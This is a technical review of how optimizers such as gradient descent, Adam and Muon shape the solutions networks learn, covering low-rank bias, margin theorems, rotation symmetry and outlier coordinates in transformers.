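If the low-rank bias comes from growth at unequal speeds, an optimizer that roughly equalizes the speeds, as Muon does, should lose it. Dragutinović and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or Not to Use Muon*, analysed spectral descent, an idealized Muon with an exact singular value decomposition and no momentum. They proved, following earlier work by Vasudeva and colleagues, that in a two-layer linear network every mode grows as

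$$w(t) = \min(t^2, \sigma)$$

The calculation for spectral descent is the same as for sign descent, but starts at zero. All modes grow at the same rate, so the weak ones reach their final values first. The proof assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance, and that the factors start out tiny and aligned with the target's singular directions. Spectral descent never visits the saddle points, which helps explain why Muon is fast.

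Their routing experiment tests what else a network loses when it loses the ordering. The task is to map each of the numbers 1 to 4 to a fixed output vector. The number can come from any of seven input sources, each of which represents the four numbers with its own set of perpendicular vectors, and the answer can go to any of seven output sources. Each input source has its own linear encoder and each output source has its own linear decoder. They are all connected through one shared hidden layer, a 64×64 matrix, and the network has no nonlinearities. During training, input source $j$ is paired only with output sources $j$ and $j+1$ (counting in a circle), which covers 14 of the 49 possible combinations. The hidden layer is large enough to store those 14 separately. It could also hold a single four-dimensional code for the numbers that all the sources share, and only this solution works for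 the other 35 combinations.

The networks trained with SGD and spectral descent both fitted the training combinations perfectly, but they learned different mechanisms. The SGD network also produced the right outputs for the unseen combinations, and its hidden layer had an approximate rank of 4. The spectral descent network failed on most of the unseen combinations, and its hidden layer had a much higher effective rank, with a long tail of smaller singular values.

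The growth law suggests why. Under SGD, a direction in the hidden layer that serves many combinations receives gradient from all of them, so it behaves like a mode with a large target and grows faster than directions that serve only one. Spectral descent removes this advantage, and the solution it reaches then depends on other factors, such as the random initial weights. The experiment was small, was designed to expose the difference, and used spectral descent rather than Muon itself.

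Dragutinović and Ranganath used the full Muon in a second experiment, on a small transformer, the architecture behind large language models. It had two layers with two attention heads each (components that carry information from one position in a sequence to another). They trained it to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, then tested it on steps of −2. The network trained with SGD handled these nearly as well as steps of 2. The Muon network did poorly, even with stronger weight decay, and so did networks trained with Adam and AdamW.

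But SGD's advantage disappeared when they replaced the squared error with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, when they normalized the activations in each layer, and when they added feed-forward layers between the attention layers. Language models normally have all three. The result shows that the choice of optimizer can matter in a transformer, but it is weak evidence about Muon in language-model pretraining.

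Learning the strongest feature first is not always helpful. In a third experiment, handwritten digits carried an extra pixel that revealed the label. When the pixel was faint, SGD relied on the digit more than Muon did. As the pixel became brighter, SGD's performance suffered more than Muon's or Adam's, presumably because the pixel was now the feature that grew fastest.

### Noise, and networks that aren't linear

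The proof for spectral descent also assumes exact gradients, whereas practical training uses noisy ones. Jacobs and Burkholz showed that noise can bring the ordering back. Consider the sign of a single gradient plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the gradient is 0.1, the sign comes out right 54% of the time and the average step is 0.08. If the gradient is 0.4, the average step is 0.31. On average, then, the step is again nearly proportional to the gradient, as long as the gradient is small compared with the noise. In their model, which makes the noise shrink along with the loss, the two-layer growth law becomes

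$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \sqrt{w}\,(\sigma - w)$$

up to a change in the unit of time. Large modes come first again, though less distinctly than under gradient descent, because $\sqrt w$ holds small modes back less than $w$ does. More layers strengthen the ordering. This qualifies the case against Muon, but it doesn't settle it. The routing experiment already used batches of only 14 examples, and spectral descent still missed the shared solution.

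Jacobs and Burkholz also looked for the effect in transformers trained with Muon. In an image classifier, the effective rank of the matrix product that governs attention rose by about 42% from the smallest batches to the largest. In a language model with 162 million weights, quadrupling the batch size raised the summed effective rank by only 0.6%, from 42,928 to 43,182, though this was well outside the variation between runs. The increase was about half as large when they scaled the step size with the batch size.

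Measurements of trained transformers only partly match the linear theory. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) reports that the effective rank of a small image transformer's internal representations, averaged over twelve layers, was 6.88 with Muon, 3.39 with SGD and 1.86 with Adam. Muon's rank was higher than SGD's, as the theory predicts. Adam's was lower than SGD's, though it should have been higher if Adam behaved like sign descent in the two-mode example. The paper also interprets higher rank as a sign of richer features that transfer better to new tasks, which is the opposite of Dragutinović and Ranganath's conclusion. Whether low rank helps presumably depends on whether the task has a simple shared structure.

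The theory has some support beyond linear networks, since Razin and Cohen found a similar preference for low rank in tensor factorization, which corresponds to a certain type of nonlinear network. No comparable theorem exists for standard deep networks, and their weights may not start small enough for the modes to separate. Low rank in a trained network can also have other causes, such as weight decay, so it doesn't by itself show that the strongest modes grew first.

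## What does Adam choose instead?

Gradient descent is the optimizer theorists understand best, but developers train almost all large language models with Adam, AdamW or, more recently, Muon, as Gronich and Vardi note. Adam's first step is sign descent. Whether later steps also resemble it depends on how large the gradients are compared with ε, the small constant in Adam's denominator.

### From sign descent to gradient descent

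At the default settings, Adam's average of the gradient reaches back about 10 steps, and its average of the squared gradient about 1,000. Suppose a weight's gradient $g$ changes little over that time. Then $\hat m$ is close to $g$ and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ is close to $|g|$, so Adam moves the weight downhill by about

$$\eta\,\frac{|g|}{|g|+\varepsilon}$$

If two weights have gradients of $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-5}$, and ε has its default value of $10^{-8}$, the fractions $|g|/(|g|+\varepsilon)$ are 0.99999 and 0.999, so both weights move by almost exactly $\eta$, as in sign descent. If both gradients shrink by a factor of ten million, to $10^{-10}$ and $10^{-12}$, the fractions become 0.0099 and 0.0001. The first weight then moves about a hundred times as far as the second, so the steps are nearly proportional to the gradients, as in gradient descent with a step size of $\eta/\varepsilon$.

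On separable data, the loss and its gradients tend to zero. Any fixed positive ε, however small, eventually exceeds the gradients, so the limit of training depends on whether ε is exactly zero.

### The max-norm margin

Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, proved that a linear classifier trained by Adam with ε = 0 approaches the largest possible max-norm margin. The theorem covers the logistic and exponential losses, when every step uses all the training examples. The step sizes must shrink to zero slowly enough that their sum is infinite, $\beta_1$ must not exceed $\beta_2$, and every weight must start with a nonzero gradient. If only one direction attains the largest margin, the weights converge to that direction.

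The corresponding proof for steepest descent relied on the norm of the weights growing by at most one unit for every unit travelled. A similar bound is less obvious for Adam, because when a gradient suddenly grows, the short average reacts before the long one and the weight can move by several times $\eta$ in one step. Zhang and colleagues proved that these excesses average out, so that in the long run no weight travels much further than the sum of the step sizes, which is also the limit for sign descent.

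On the earlier training inputs (1, 2) and (4, 4), Adam therefore approaches the direction (1, 1), as sign descent does. Gradient descent's classifier labels the new point (−3, 2) positive, but Adam's classifier labels it negative.

Adam can also approach the largest margin much faster than gradient descent. With step sizes proportional to $1/\sqrt t$, Zhang and colleagues' bound on Adam's distance to the largest margin shrinks like $t^{-1/4}$, whereas gradient descent with a constant step size converges at a rate of $1/\log t$. Adam is faster because its steps do not shrink along with the gradient. With step sizes proportional to $1/t$, however, its bound is no better than $1/\log t$.

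### What a positive ε changes

Wang and colleagues proved in 2022 that Adam with a fixed positive ε approaches the largest Euclidean margin, just as gradient descent does. The two theorems are compatible because they describe the limits of slightly different algorithms. But a real training run uses a positive ε and stops after finitely many steps, so neither limit determines which classifier it produces.

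The example with two training inputs is simple enough to calculate. Suppose that the steps are infinitesimal, the weights start at zero, and Adam's averages follow the gradients exactly. With the exponential loss and ε = $10^{-8}$, the weights develop as follows, where training time is again the sum of the step sizes:

| Training time | Loss | Weights | $w_2/w_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $1.2\times10^{-4}$ | (3.00, 3.00) | 1.00 |
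| 6.4 | $10^{-8}$ | (6.06, 6.18) | 1.02 |
| $10^3$ | $2\times10^{-12}$ | (7.87, 9.53) | 1.21 |
| $10^6$ | $2\times10^{-15}$ | (9.25, 12.30) | 1.33 |
| $10^{12}$ | $2\times10^{-21}$ | (12.01, 17.82) | 1.48 |

The gradients fall to about the size of ε at a training time of 6.4. After that, the steps gradually turn toward the direction (1, 2), but the weights are already near (6, 6) and must move a long way before their direction changes much. The prediction for (−3, 2) becomes positive only when $w_2/w_1$ passes 1.5, at a training time of about $7\times10^{12}$. With a constant step size of 0.001, that is $7\times10^{15}$ steps, which would take more than 200,000 years at a thousand steps per second.

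Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, proved that this gap between two time scales is general. They studied full-batch Adam with a small positive ε and step sizes proportional to $t^{-a}$, where $a$ lies between 1/3 and 1. The first time scale is the number of steps until the updates become proportional to the gradients:

$$T_{\text{update}} \approx \left(\log\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{1/(1-a)}$$

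up to a constant factor. At that point the classifier still has nearly the largest max-norm margin. The second is the number of steps until the Euclidean margin exceeds that of every max-norm-optimal classifier by a fixed amount:

$$T_{\text{Euclidean}} \approx \varepsilon^{-c/(1-a)}$$

where $c$ stands for a positive quantity that stays between two constants as ε shrinks. The theorem assumes that no classifier is optimal in both norms.

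The difference arises because the sign-like phase leaves weights whose size is proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Changing their direction by a fixed amount means moving them a comparable distance. Once Adam behaves like gradient descent, the distance they move grows only as the logarithm of training time, so the change takes a time that is a power of $1/\varepsilon$.

The schedule determines how many steps this training time requires. In the two-input example with step sizes of $0.001/\sqrt t$, the change in the updates would come after about ten million steps and the change in the prediction after about $10^{31}$. If the step sizes shrink like $1/t$, training time grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. Fan and Szepesvári showed that the first time scale then becomes a power of $1/\varepsilon$ and the second an exponential of such a power. With step sizes of $1/t$, the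 prediction in the example would change after roughly $e^{7\times10^{12}}$ steps.

A larger ε makes the second phase start earlier. With ε = $10^{-4}$, the prediction in the example changes at a training time of about 1.5 million. The position of ε in the formula also matters. In the version with ε, Zhang and colleagues put it inside the square root, as $\sqrt{v_t+\varepsilon}$, so its size matters relative to the squared gradient. A value of $10^{-8}$ would then outweigh the squared gradient once the gradient falls below about $10^{-4}$.

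Fan and Szepesvári checked their predictions on eight artificial data sets with 64 examples and 128 features each. At ε = $10^{-11}$, they measured the classifier when the updates differed from pure gradient steps by only 6%. Its Euclidean margin still fell short of the largest possible one by about 83% of the difference between that maximum and the Euclidean margin of the max-norm solution.

They also trained a small ReLU network to tell 50 images of the digit 3 from 50 images of the digit 6. It typically classified all the training images correctly within eight steps. With ε = $10^{-8}$, the updates became gradient-like after about 3,000 steps, but after 100,000 steps, 70% of the gap remained between sign descent's Euclidean margin and gradient descent's. With ε = $10^{-4}$, half remained. The step size was constant, which the theorem doesn't cover, and the reference margins came from other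 training runs because nobody can compute the true maximum for such a network. The experiment therefore supports the order of events but not the exact rates.

Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification*, extended the max-norm theorem to more than two classes and saw the same two phases in experiments. They wrote that the Euclidean phase arrives "only after unrealistically long training periods" at the values of ε that people use. So for linear classifiers with the default ε, the max-norm result better describes what Adam does in practice, although the Euclidean result is correct in the limit.

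### One example at a time

The theorems above assume that every step uses the whole training set, but in practice each step uses a small batch. SGD approaches the largest Euclidean margin at any batch size. However, Baek, Song and Yun (2025) showed in *Implicit Bias of Per-Sample Adam on Separable Data* that batch size can change Adam's limit, even without ε.

The cause is the order in which Adam squares and averages gradients. Suppose there are two training examples. For one weight their gradients are 1 and −0.8, and for another they are 0.1 and 0.1. Both pairs average 0.1. Full-batch Adam squares this average, so it divides 0.1 by 0.1 and moves both weights by $\eta$. With one example per batch, Adam averages the squares instead. For the first weight, the denominator becomes $\sqrt{(1+0.64)/2}$, or about 0.91, and the average step is only $0.11\,\eta$. The second weight still moves by $\eta$.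 Adam with small batches therefore takes smaller steps for weights whose gradients differ between examples.

In some data sets this removes the max-norm preference completely. Baek and colleagues considered examples whose entries all have the same absolute value, such as these four, all with the label +1:

$$(1,1,1,1),\quad (2,2,2,-2),\quad (3,3,-3,-3),\quad (4,-4,4,-4)$$

The gradient of each example is a multiple of that example, so the squared gradient is the same for all four weights. Dividing by the root of the averaged squares therefore changes the length of a step but not its direction. Adam then acts as a form of gradient descent in which some examples count more than others. Baek and colleagues proved that Adam approaches the largest Euclidean margin on such data if it processes the examples one at a time in a fixed order. The proof assumes that the loss tends to zero and that the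 step sizes shrink like $t^{-a}$ with $2/3 < a \le 1$.

For these four examples, the Euclidean solution has weights in the ratio 19 : 13 : 11 : 5, while in every max-norm solution the first two weights are equal. In Baek and colleagues' experiment, Adam with one example per batch converged to the Euclidean solution, and full-batch Adam converged to a max-norm solution.

Most data sets fall between these extremes. On ten random points in 50 dimensions, Adam with one example per batch settled on a direction that matched neither solution but was closer to the Euclidean one. For $\beta_2$ close to 1, Baek and colleagues describe the limit as the direction with the largest margin in a norm that depends on the data, assuming that the direction converges. On the inputs (1, 2) and (4, 4), the batch size should make no difference, because the example (1, 2) soon supplies almost the entire gradient.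 With one relevant example, it doesn't matter whether Adam squares the gradients before or after averaging them.

Signum, which applies sign descent to a running average of the gradient, behaves differently from Adam. Baek and colleagues proved that it approaches the largest max-norm margin at any batch size, provided its running average has a long enough memory. Signum combines the gradients of many examples before taking the sign, and it keeps no average of squared gradients in which differences between examples could build up.

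Adam's implicit bias thus depends on the whole training configuration, including ε, the step-size schedule, the batch size, the length of training, the data and, with small batches, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$. *Stability Annealing Selects the Implicit Bias of Smoothed Sign Descent* (2026) studies a version of Adam without running averages in which ε shrinks during training. For the exponential loss, the speed at which ε shrinks determines where the selected classifier lies between the Euclidean and max-norm solutions.

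### Max-norm margins in networks

For networks, Wang and colleagues proved in 2021 that Adam with ε but without the running average of the gradient tends towards stationary points of the Euclidean margin problem. Gronich and Vardi proved that if full-batch Adam without ε trains a homogeneous network, and the direction of the weights converges with a positive margin, the limit is a stationary point of the max-norm margin problem instead.

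The conditions differ considerably from ordinary practice. For a network of order $L$, the step size must shrink faster than $t^{1/L-1}$, which for a deep network is almost as fast as $1/t$. The gradient must also vary continuously with the weights. This holds for the squared ReLU but not for the ReLU, which has a kink at zero. The proof would still work for ReLU networks if, for every training example, each neuron eventually stayed either on or off, but Gronich and Vardi report that this did not appear to happen in their experiments.

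Those experiments used two-layer networks trained to classify 2,048 handwritten digits as odd or even, with ε set to $10^{-20}$ to keep it negligible. Adam and Signum reached the largest max-norm margins, normalized gradient descent reached the largest Euclidean margin, and Muon reached the largest margin in its spectral norm. The pattern was the same with ordinary ReLU units, despite the gap in the theory. Signum's max-norm margin was larger than Adam's, probably because Signum is closer to pure sign descent.

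Gronich and Vardi also analysed the common setup where Muon trains the weight matrices and Adam trains the remaining parameters. Together, the two optimizers tend toward a large margin in a combined norm, and the ratio of their step sizes determines how much each part contributes to that norm. Changing only one step size therefore changes which solution training tends toward, as well as how fast it proceeds.

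### Strong features and weak ones

A margin theorem doesn't identify which features of the input a network uses. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares the features that networks use when trained with Adam and with gradient descent. It begins with artificial data in which two features carry information about the label. The positive examples form two clusters, one above the other, and the negative examples form a single cluster to their left. In one simulation, the positive clusters are centred at (0.225, 0.3) and (0.225, −0.3), and the negative cluster at (−0.375, 0).

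The first feature alone separates the classes fairly well, but the second one helps. For instance, the point (−0.1, 0.4) is closer to the upper positive cluster than to the negative one, although its first feature is negative. With little noise, the best classifier is close to the sign of $2x_1 + |x_2|$, which has a bent boundary and labels this point positive.

Vasudeva and colleagues analysed a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, assuming unlimited data and equal noise in both features. They fixed the output weights at +1 or −1 and used a simplified loss that is linear in the score. Under gradient descent with infinitesimal steps, every neuron turns towards the first axis. In the limit, the network classifies by the sign of $x_1$ and misclassifies (−0.1, 0.4).

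A neuron with a positive output weight that starts tilted slightly upwards receives a small upward gradient in the second feature. Sign descent turns this into a full-sized step, so the neuron ends up on the diagonal (1, 1). One that starts tilted downwards ends up on (1, −1). Neurons with a negative output weight alternate between steps up and down and end up on (−1, 0). Near the boundary, a wide network's output is then proportional to $3x_1 + |x_2|$, which labels (−0.1, 0.4) correctly.

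Under gradient descent, the rows of the hidden layer's weight matrix are all multiples of (1, 0), so the matrix approaches rank one. Under sign descent, it approaches rank two. Gradient descent's bias toward low rank here resembles the one in matrix factorization, but it can't come from two layers amplifying each other's growth, because the output weights are fixed.

The theorem for sign descent holds only for moderate noise. For Adam with long averages, Vasudeva and colleagues proved a similar result only for data without noise, where the difference between the optimizers is smaller. With 5,000 training examples and the usual logistic loss, Adam's test accuracy was only 0.32 percentage points higher than gradient descent's, and 0.6 points higher when the clusters were closer together.

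They found much larger differences when they gave networks a misleading shortcut. In one experiment, the networks had to tell images of the digit 0 from images of 1 and 2. The 0s had a red patch in the corner and the other digits had a green one, and at test time they swapped the colours. In another, called Dominoes, each image showed a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or a truck. The photograph always matched the label, and the digit matched it 95% of the time. In a third, the input was a list of binary values, with a complicated rule that always gave the label and a simple one that usually did.

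| Experiment and measure | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured patch: accuracy with swapped colours | 66.6% | 86% |
| Coloured patch: agreement with a linear model | 95.5% | 84% |
| Dominoes: accuracy on the worst group | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| Dominoes: the same, after retraining the last layer | 71.0% | 84.7% |
| Binary rules: test accuracy | 89.6% | 97.9% |

In Dominoes, the worst group is the combination of digit and photograph on which the network does worst. Both networks failed on it, and even Adam's accuracy of 14.2% is far below the 50% expected from guessing. Retraining only the last layer, on data in which the digit no longer predicted the label, raised accuracy to 71.0% for SGD and 84.7% for Adam. Both networks therefore already contained much of the information about the photograph, but their original output layers made little use of it. Adam's network contained more of this information,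 which is better evidence of a difference in mechanism than the original scores.

Adam also did better on the worst-performing groups in four standard benchmarks with misleading features, two of images and two of text. Vasudeva and colleagues don't conclude that Adam is better in general. They point out that a preference for simple features can help when the test data resemble the training data.

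Sign-like steps give weak features more influence than gradient descent would, which can improve or harm predictions depending on what those features are. The effect was harmful in a classification problem that Wilson and colleagues constructed, where two constant features outweighed the informative one.

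## Does Adam's coordinate system leave a mark inside the network?

Adam gives every weight its own step size, so its path depends on the axes along which the weights are stored. In a linear model, each axis corresponds to one input feature. The internal axes of a network often have no such meaning before training, because rotating the coordinates between two linear layers and undoing the rotation in the second does not change the output or the loss. For example, if $W = UV^\top$, then $UQ$ and $VQ$ give the same product as $U$ and $V$ for any rotation $Q$. If training ends at a different product after such a rotation, the difference comes from the optimizer, because nothing else in the problem depends on the choice of axes.

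Attention has the same symmetry. The score that sets how much position $i$ takes from position $j$ is proportional to $x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j$, where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are a head's query and key weights and $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the vectors at the two positions. Replacing the weights with $AW_Q$ and $AW_K$, for any rotation $A$, leaves every score the same. The symmetry is smaller in models such as Llama because their rotary position encodings turn pairs of query and key coordinates by an angle that depends on position. In these models, only rotations within those pairs leave the scores unchanged.

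The residual stream of a transformer, the running list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to, is approximately symmetric under rotation. Layers read and write the stream through matrices, so we can rotate the stream and adjust the matrices to cancel the rotation. The symmetry is not exact because LayerNorm, a normalization step, subtracts the average over the coordinates and then rescales each coordinate by its own learned factor.

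### Squares don't rotate

If both factors rotate by $Q$, their gradients rotate by $Q$ too. Gradient descent subtracts a multiple of the gradient, so a run from a rotated start remains a rotated copy of the original run at every step. Adam divides each entry of the gradient by the square root of a running average of that entry's squares. The gradient (1, 0) has squares (1, 0). After a 45-degree rotation, it becomes about (0.71, 0.71), with squares (0.5, 0.5), which are not a rotation of (1, 0). Adam therefore scales the two gradients differently, and the second run does not remain a rotated copy of the first.

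Suppose a model outputs the single number $u\cdot v$, where $u$ and $v$ have two entries each, and the target is 1. One run starts with both vectors at (0.1, 0), and a second starts with them rotated by 45 degrees, at (0.0707, 0.0707). Both models output 0.01. A gradient descent step of size 0.5 raises both outputs to 0.022. Adam's first step, with a step size of 0.01, changes only the first entry of each vector in the first run but both entries in the second, so the outputs become 0.0121 and 0.0130. Both runs would eventually reach the target here, but when many different products fit the data, the two runs may reach different ones.

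Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, worked out which update rules respect the symmetry. A rule that uses only the current gradient matrix $G$ respects it exactly when the update has the form

$$H(GG^\top)\,G$$

for some matrix $H$ that depends only on $GG^\top$. The entries of $GG^\top$ record the lengths of the rows of $G$ and the angles between them, which a rotation preserves. For steepest descent it is enough to check that the norm stays the same when the rows rotate. The Euclidean and spectral norms pass, so gradient descent and Muon respect the symmetry, while the max-norm fails. Adam respects it only for special rotations that reorder the coordinates or flip their signs. A variant called scalar-Adam, which divides every entry by one shared scale, respects it fully, because a rotation doesn't change the mean squared gradient.

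### Nine optimizers on one problem

To test whether the symmetry affects the solution, Singh used each optimizer to try to recover a hidden 40×40 matrix of rank 3 from 462 measurements, each a randomly weighted sum of all 1,600 entries. Infinitely many matrices fit these measurements. Each optimizer trained two full-sized factors of the learned matrix without weight decay, starting near zero and stopping when the loss fell below $10^{-7}$. The recovery error is the distance between the learned matrix and the hidden one, divided by the size of the hidden one.

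Three of the nine optimizers are new here. Shampoo multiplies the gradient on both sides by matrices built from past gradients, Lion is a form of sign descent with momentum, and Adafactor saves memory by storing only row and column averages of Adam's squared gradients.

| Optimizer | Respects rotation symmetry | Recovery error | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | yes | 0.000 | 2.95 |
| Gradient descent | yes | 0.131 | 4.51 |
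| Scalar-Adam | yes | 0.201 | 5.43 |
| Shampoo | yes | 0.286 | 6.95 |
| Lion | no | 0.425 | 10.58 |
| Signum | no | 0.445 | 7.83 |
| RMSProp | no | 0.527 | 12.80 |
| Adafactor | no | 0.543 | 10.72 |
| Adam | no | 0.573 | 14.37 |

The two groups did not overlap in any of the three random seeds. However, Singh chose each optimizer's step size by its recovery error, which can only be computed if the answer is already known. Adam's error stayed between 0.56 and 0.58 over a hundredfold range of step sizes, but Muon's varied a lot and was above 0.9 at the step size that fitted the data fastest.

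Muon grows all modes at the same rate, so its perfect score is surprising, but the hidden matrix had exactly three modes. When Singh added a tail of weaker modes, gradient descent overtook Muon once the tail made up about 4% of the matrix's squared size.

Larger matrices, up to 256×256, produced two exceptions. Signum recovered the hidden matrix almost perfectly when its step size shrank slowly enough over a long run, even though it breaks the symmetry. Shampoo respects the symmetry but, with a fixed damping constant added to its accumulated gradients, did worse than Adam at four of the five sizes. Singh also built another symmetric optimizer, whose error on the original problem was 0.61. So respecting the symmetry is neither necessary nor sufficient for finding the low-rank solution. It guarantees only that a rotated start leads to the same product. The quality of that product also depends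 on how fast the optimizer grows weak modes relative to strong ones.

Adam differs from scalar-Adam in both respects, since its separate step sizes break the symmetry and also speed up weak directions. Singh first blended the two optimizers' denominators in varying proportions. The recovery error fell steadily from 0.570 for pure Adam to 0.201 for pure scalar-Adam. (The 0.570 differs slightly from the value in the table because the step sizes differed.) Singh then tried an intermediate design, row pooling, in which all entries in a row of a factor share one scale. A rotation mixes entries only within rows, so row pooling restores the symmetry but still lets different rows move at different speeds. Its error was 0.461. The share of Adam's gap that it closed is

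$$\frac{0.570-0.461}{0.570-0.201} \approx 30\%$$

Singh attributes that 30% to the broken symmetry and the rest to the unequal step sizes. But row pooling also leaves fewer distinct step sizes, so the broken symmetry could account for less than 30%. For effective rank, row pooling closed about 60% of the gap.

Adam also reaches a different solution from gradient descent on real data. Singh used four hyperspectral images, which record many wavelength bands for every pixel, and had the optimizers fill in missing entries. As the step size shrank, scalar-Adam's matrix kept approaching the one that gradient descent found. Adam's matrix stopped approaching it while still roughly 500 to 6,000 times as far away as two gradient descent runs with different step sizes were from each other, so large steps don't explain the difference. When each optimizer used its best step size, which one predicted the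 missing entries better depended on the image.

The paper is a single-author preprint, and its sensing and image experiments concern products of two matrices with no nonlinearity between them.

### Twins that drift apart

Singh trained pairs of transformers that start out computing the same function, but with one twin's query and key weights randomly rotated in every head. Both twins see the same data in the same order, so an optimizer that respects this rotational symmetry should keep them equivalent. A control pair starts with a random difference of $10^{-7}$ in the weights instead of a rotation, to measure how fast rounding errors alone make twins diverge.

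The network had two layers with four heads each and learned addition modulo 47, in which sums wrap around to zero at 47. Singh removed the biases and any normalization of queries and keys to make the symmetry exact. With Adam, the rotated twins' outputs differed by 0.3% to 0.5% after one step, about ten thousand times the difference between the control pair's outputs. By the end of training, their query-key products $W_Q^\top W_K$ differed by 56%. With SGD and scalar-Adam, the rotated twins stayed as close as the control pair. With Muon, the rotated twins drifted apart later, but so did the control pair, which suggests numerical error rather than a broken symmetry.

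Rotating both weight matrices together leaves $W_Q^\top W_K$ unchanged, so Adam must have given the twins different attention scores, not just different coordinates. Yet their accuracies on new sums differed by at most 0.23 percentage points. The twins may still add numbers by the same algorithm, since two networks can implement one algorithm in different heads or with different weights.

The optimizers also differed in how many directions training added to the products. The change in the products since initialization had an average effective rank of 12.3 for SGD, 14.2 for scalar-Adam and 17.1 for Adam, the same order as in matrix sensing.

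Singh also averaged the weights of twins trained on text. Averaging twins trained with Adam raised the loss by 0.052, even after Singh had rotated one to match the other as closely as possible. Averaging twins trained with the symmetric optimizers did not raise the loss. Neither did merging copies that Singh fine-tuned from the public GPT-2 model, so the effect may matter little once networks share an earlier phase of training.

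### Outlier coordinates

Years earlier, Tim Dettmers had found that certain coordinates of the residual stream in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. Rotation symmetry makes this puzzling. A feature that points in a random direction in a stream of 1,280 coordinates contributes only about 3% of its size to each of them, so something must have favored the axes for single coordinates to stand out.

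In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for the cause of the outliers in a model with 200 million weights. They measured outliers by kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. Normally distributed numbers have a kurtosis of 3, while a list of 1,280 numbers in which one is 100 and the rest are zero has a kurtosis of almost 1,280. The trained model's activations had a kurtosis far above 3, but after a random rotation it was almost exactly 3, so the large values did lie along the axes.

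To test whether LayerNorm caused the outliers, Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a version that behaves the same in every rotated coordinate system. This version has a single learned scale and doesn't subtract the mean. The outliers remained and were, if anything, more extreme.

Another possible cause was the limited precision of computer arithmetic, which might make it useful to keep large and small features in separate coordinates. Elhage and colleagues rotated the trained model, and its loss barely changed. They then trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. These models performed as well as the original, and the kurtosis of their residual streams was almost exactly 3. In the model that used one rotation throughout, the outliers reappeared when the researchers rotated the activations back into the coordinates of the layers' weights. When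 every read and write had its own rotation, only slight traces of the outliers remained.

The outliers thus followed the axes of the weights, the same axes along which Adam squares gradients. Elhage and colleagues provisionally attributed the outliers to Adam but had not trained a model without it.

In 2024, Caples and Neuhaus compared Adam with SGD with momentum by training a model of 12 million weights on simple children's stories. With Adam, the kurtosis rose to more than 100 above the normal value. With SGD it stayed near normal, although SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. They called the result conclusive. It did establish that the choice of optimizer mattered in this model, but it didn't isolate the effect of Adam's treatment of axes, because the two optimizers also differ in other ways.

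A cleaner test keeps Adam and changes only its axes. *From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2025) does this with an optimizer called OrthoAdam, which draws a random rotation $Q$ for each set of weights and keeps it fixed during training. At every step, OrthoAdam computes the rotated gradient $Qg$, applies Adam's averages and division to it, and rotates the update back with $Q^\top$. It still has separate step sizes, but they apply to directions unrelated to the network's coordinates.

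They also changed the softmax, the function that turns attention scores into shares. With the standard softmax, these shares must sum to 1, so a head with nothing relevant to attend to must still attend to something, usually the first token. The modified version adds 1 to the denominator, so the shares can sum to less than 1. The table gives results for a GPT-2 model with 130 million weights. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.

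| Optimizer | Learned scale in normalization | Softmax | Perplexity | Kurtosis | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | one shared | modified | 26.6 | 140 | 432 |
| SGD with momentum, 8× longer | one shared | modified | 25.3 | 5.0 | 18 |
| OrthoAdam | one shared | modified | 26.8 | 3.0 | 44 |
| OrthoAdam | one shared | ordinary | 27.3 | 323 | 726 |
| Adam | one per coordinate | modified | 26.6 | 230 | 629 |
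| OrthoAdam | one per coordinate | modified | 26.7 | 381 | 737 |

With a shared scale and the modified softmax, replacing Adam with OrthoAdam cut the kurtosis from 140 to 3.0. Only the axes changed, so this is the best evidence that Adam's axes can cause outliers. But OrthoAdam with a separate scale for each coordinate produced even more extreme outliers than Adam did, so coordinate-wise normalization seems to be a sufficient cause too. Elhage and colleagues' test of LayerNorm is consistent with this, because they removed LayerNorm but kept Adam, which was enough to produce outliers by itself.

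The role of the softmax is less clear. Kaul and colleagues describe the attention to the first token and the outliers at other positions as separate problems. But in a small Llama model, the kurtosis at other positions was 170 with OrthoAdam alone and 181 with the modified softmax alone, and it fell to 7 only with both. The softmax compares positions, not coordinates, so it isn't obvious how it could single out an axis.

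### Do language models share their axes?

An outlier is a coordinate with unusually large values, but a coordinate of ordinary size might also carry a meaning that a random direction lacks. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, using 12 language models from six families. They ran pairs of models on the same 627 sentences. For each coordinate of one model's residual stream, they found the most strongly correlated coordinate in the other model, then measured that correlation on held-out sentences. They repeated the procedure after randomly rotating one model's coordinates, which changes the axes but preserves all distances between the sentences' representations.

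The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 with rotated ones. The difference is small, but the original axes had the higher correlation in all 12 comparisons. On average, they also matched human brain responses and linguistic features better than rotated axes did. De Varda and colleagues call the original axes "partially canonical" because they still fell well short of the best axes the team could find by optimizing the rotation.

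The training text alone cannot explain the difference. It can lead two models to represent the same features, but it can give particular axes a meaning only if the architecture, the optimizer or the distribution of starting weights breaks rotation symmetry. If all three respected that symmetry, every rotated version of a trained network would be equally likely, and the original axes would have no advantage on average.

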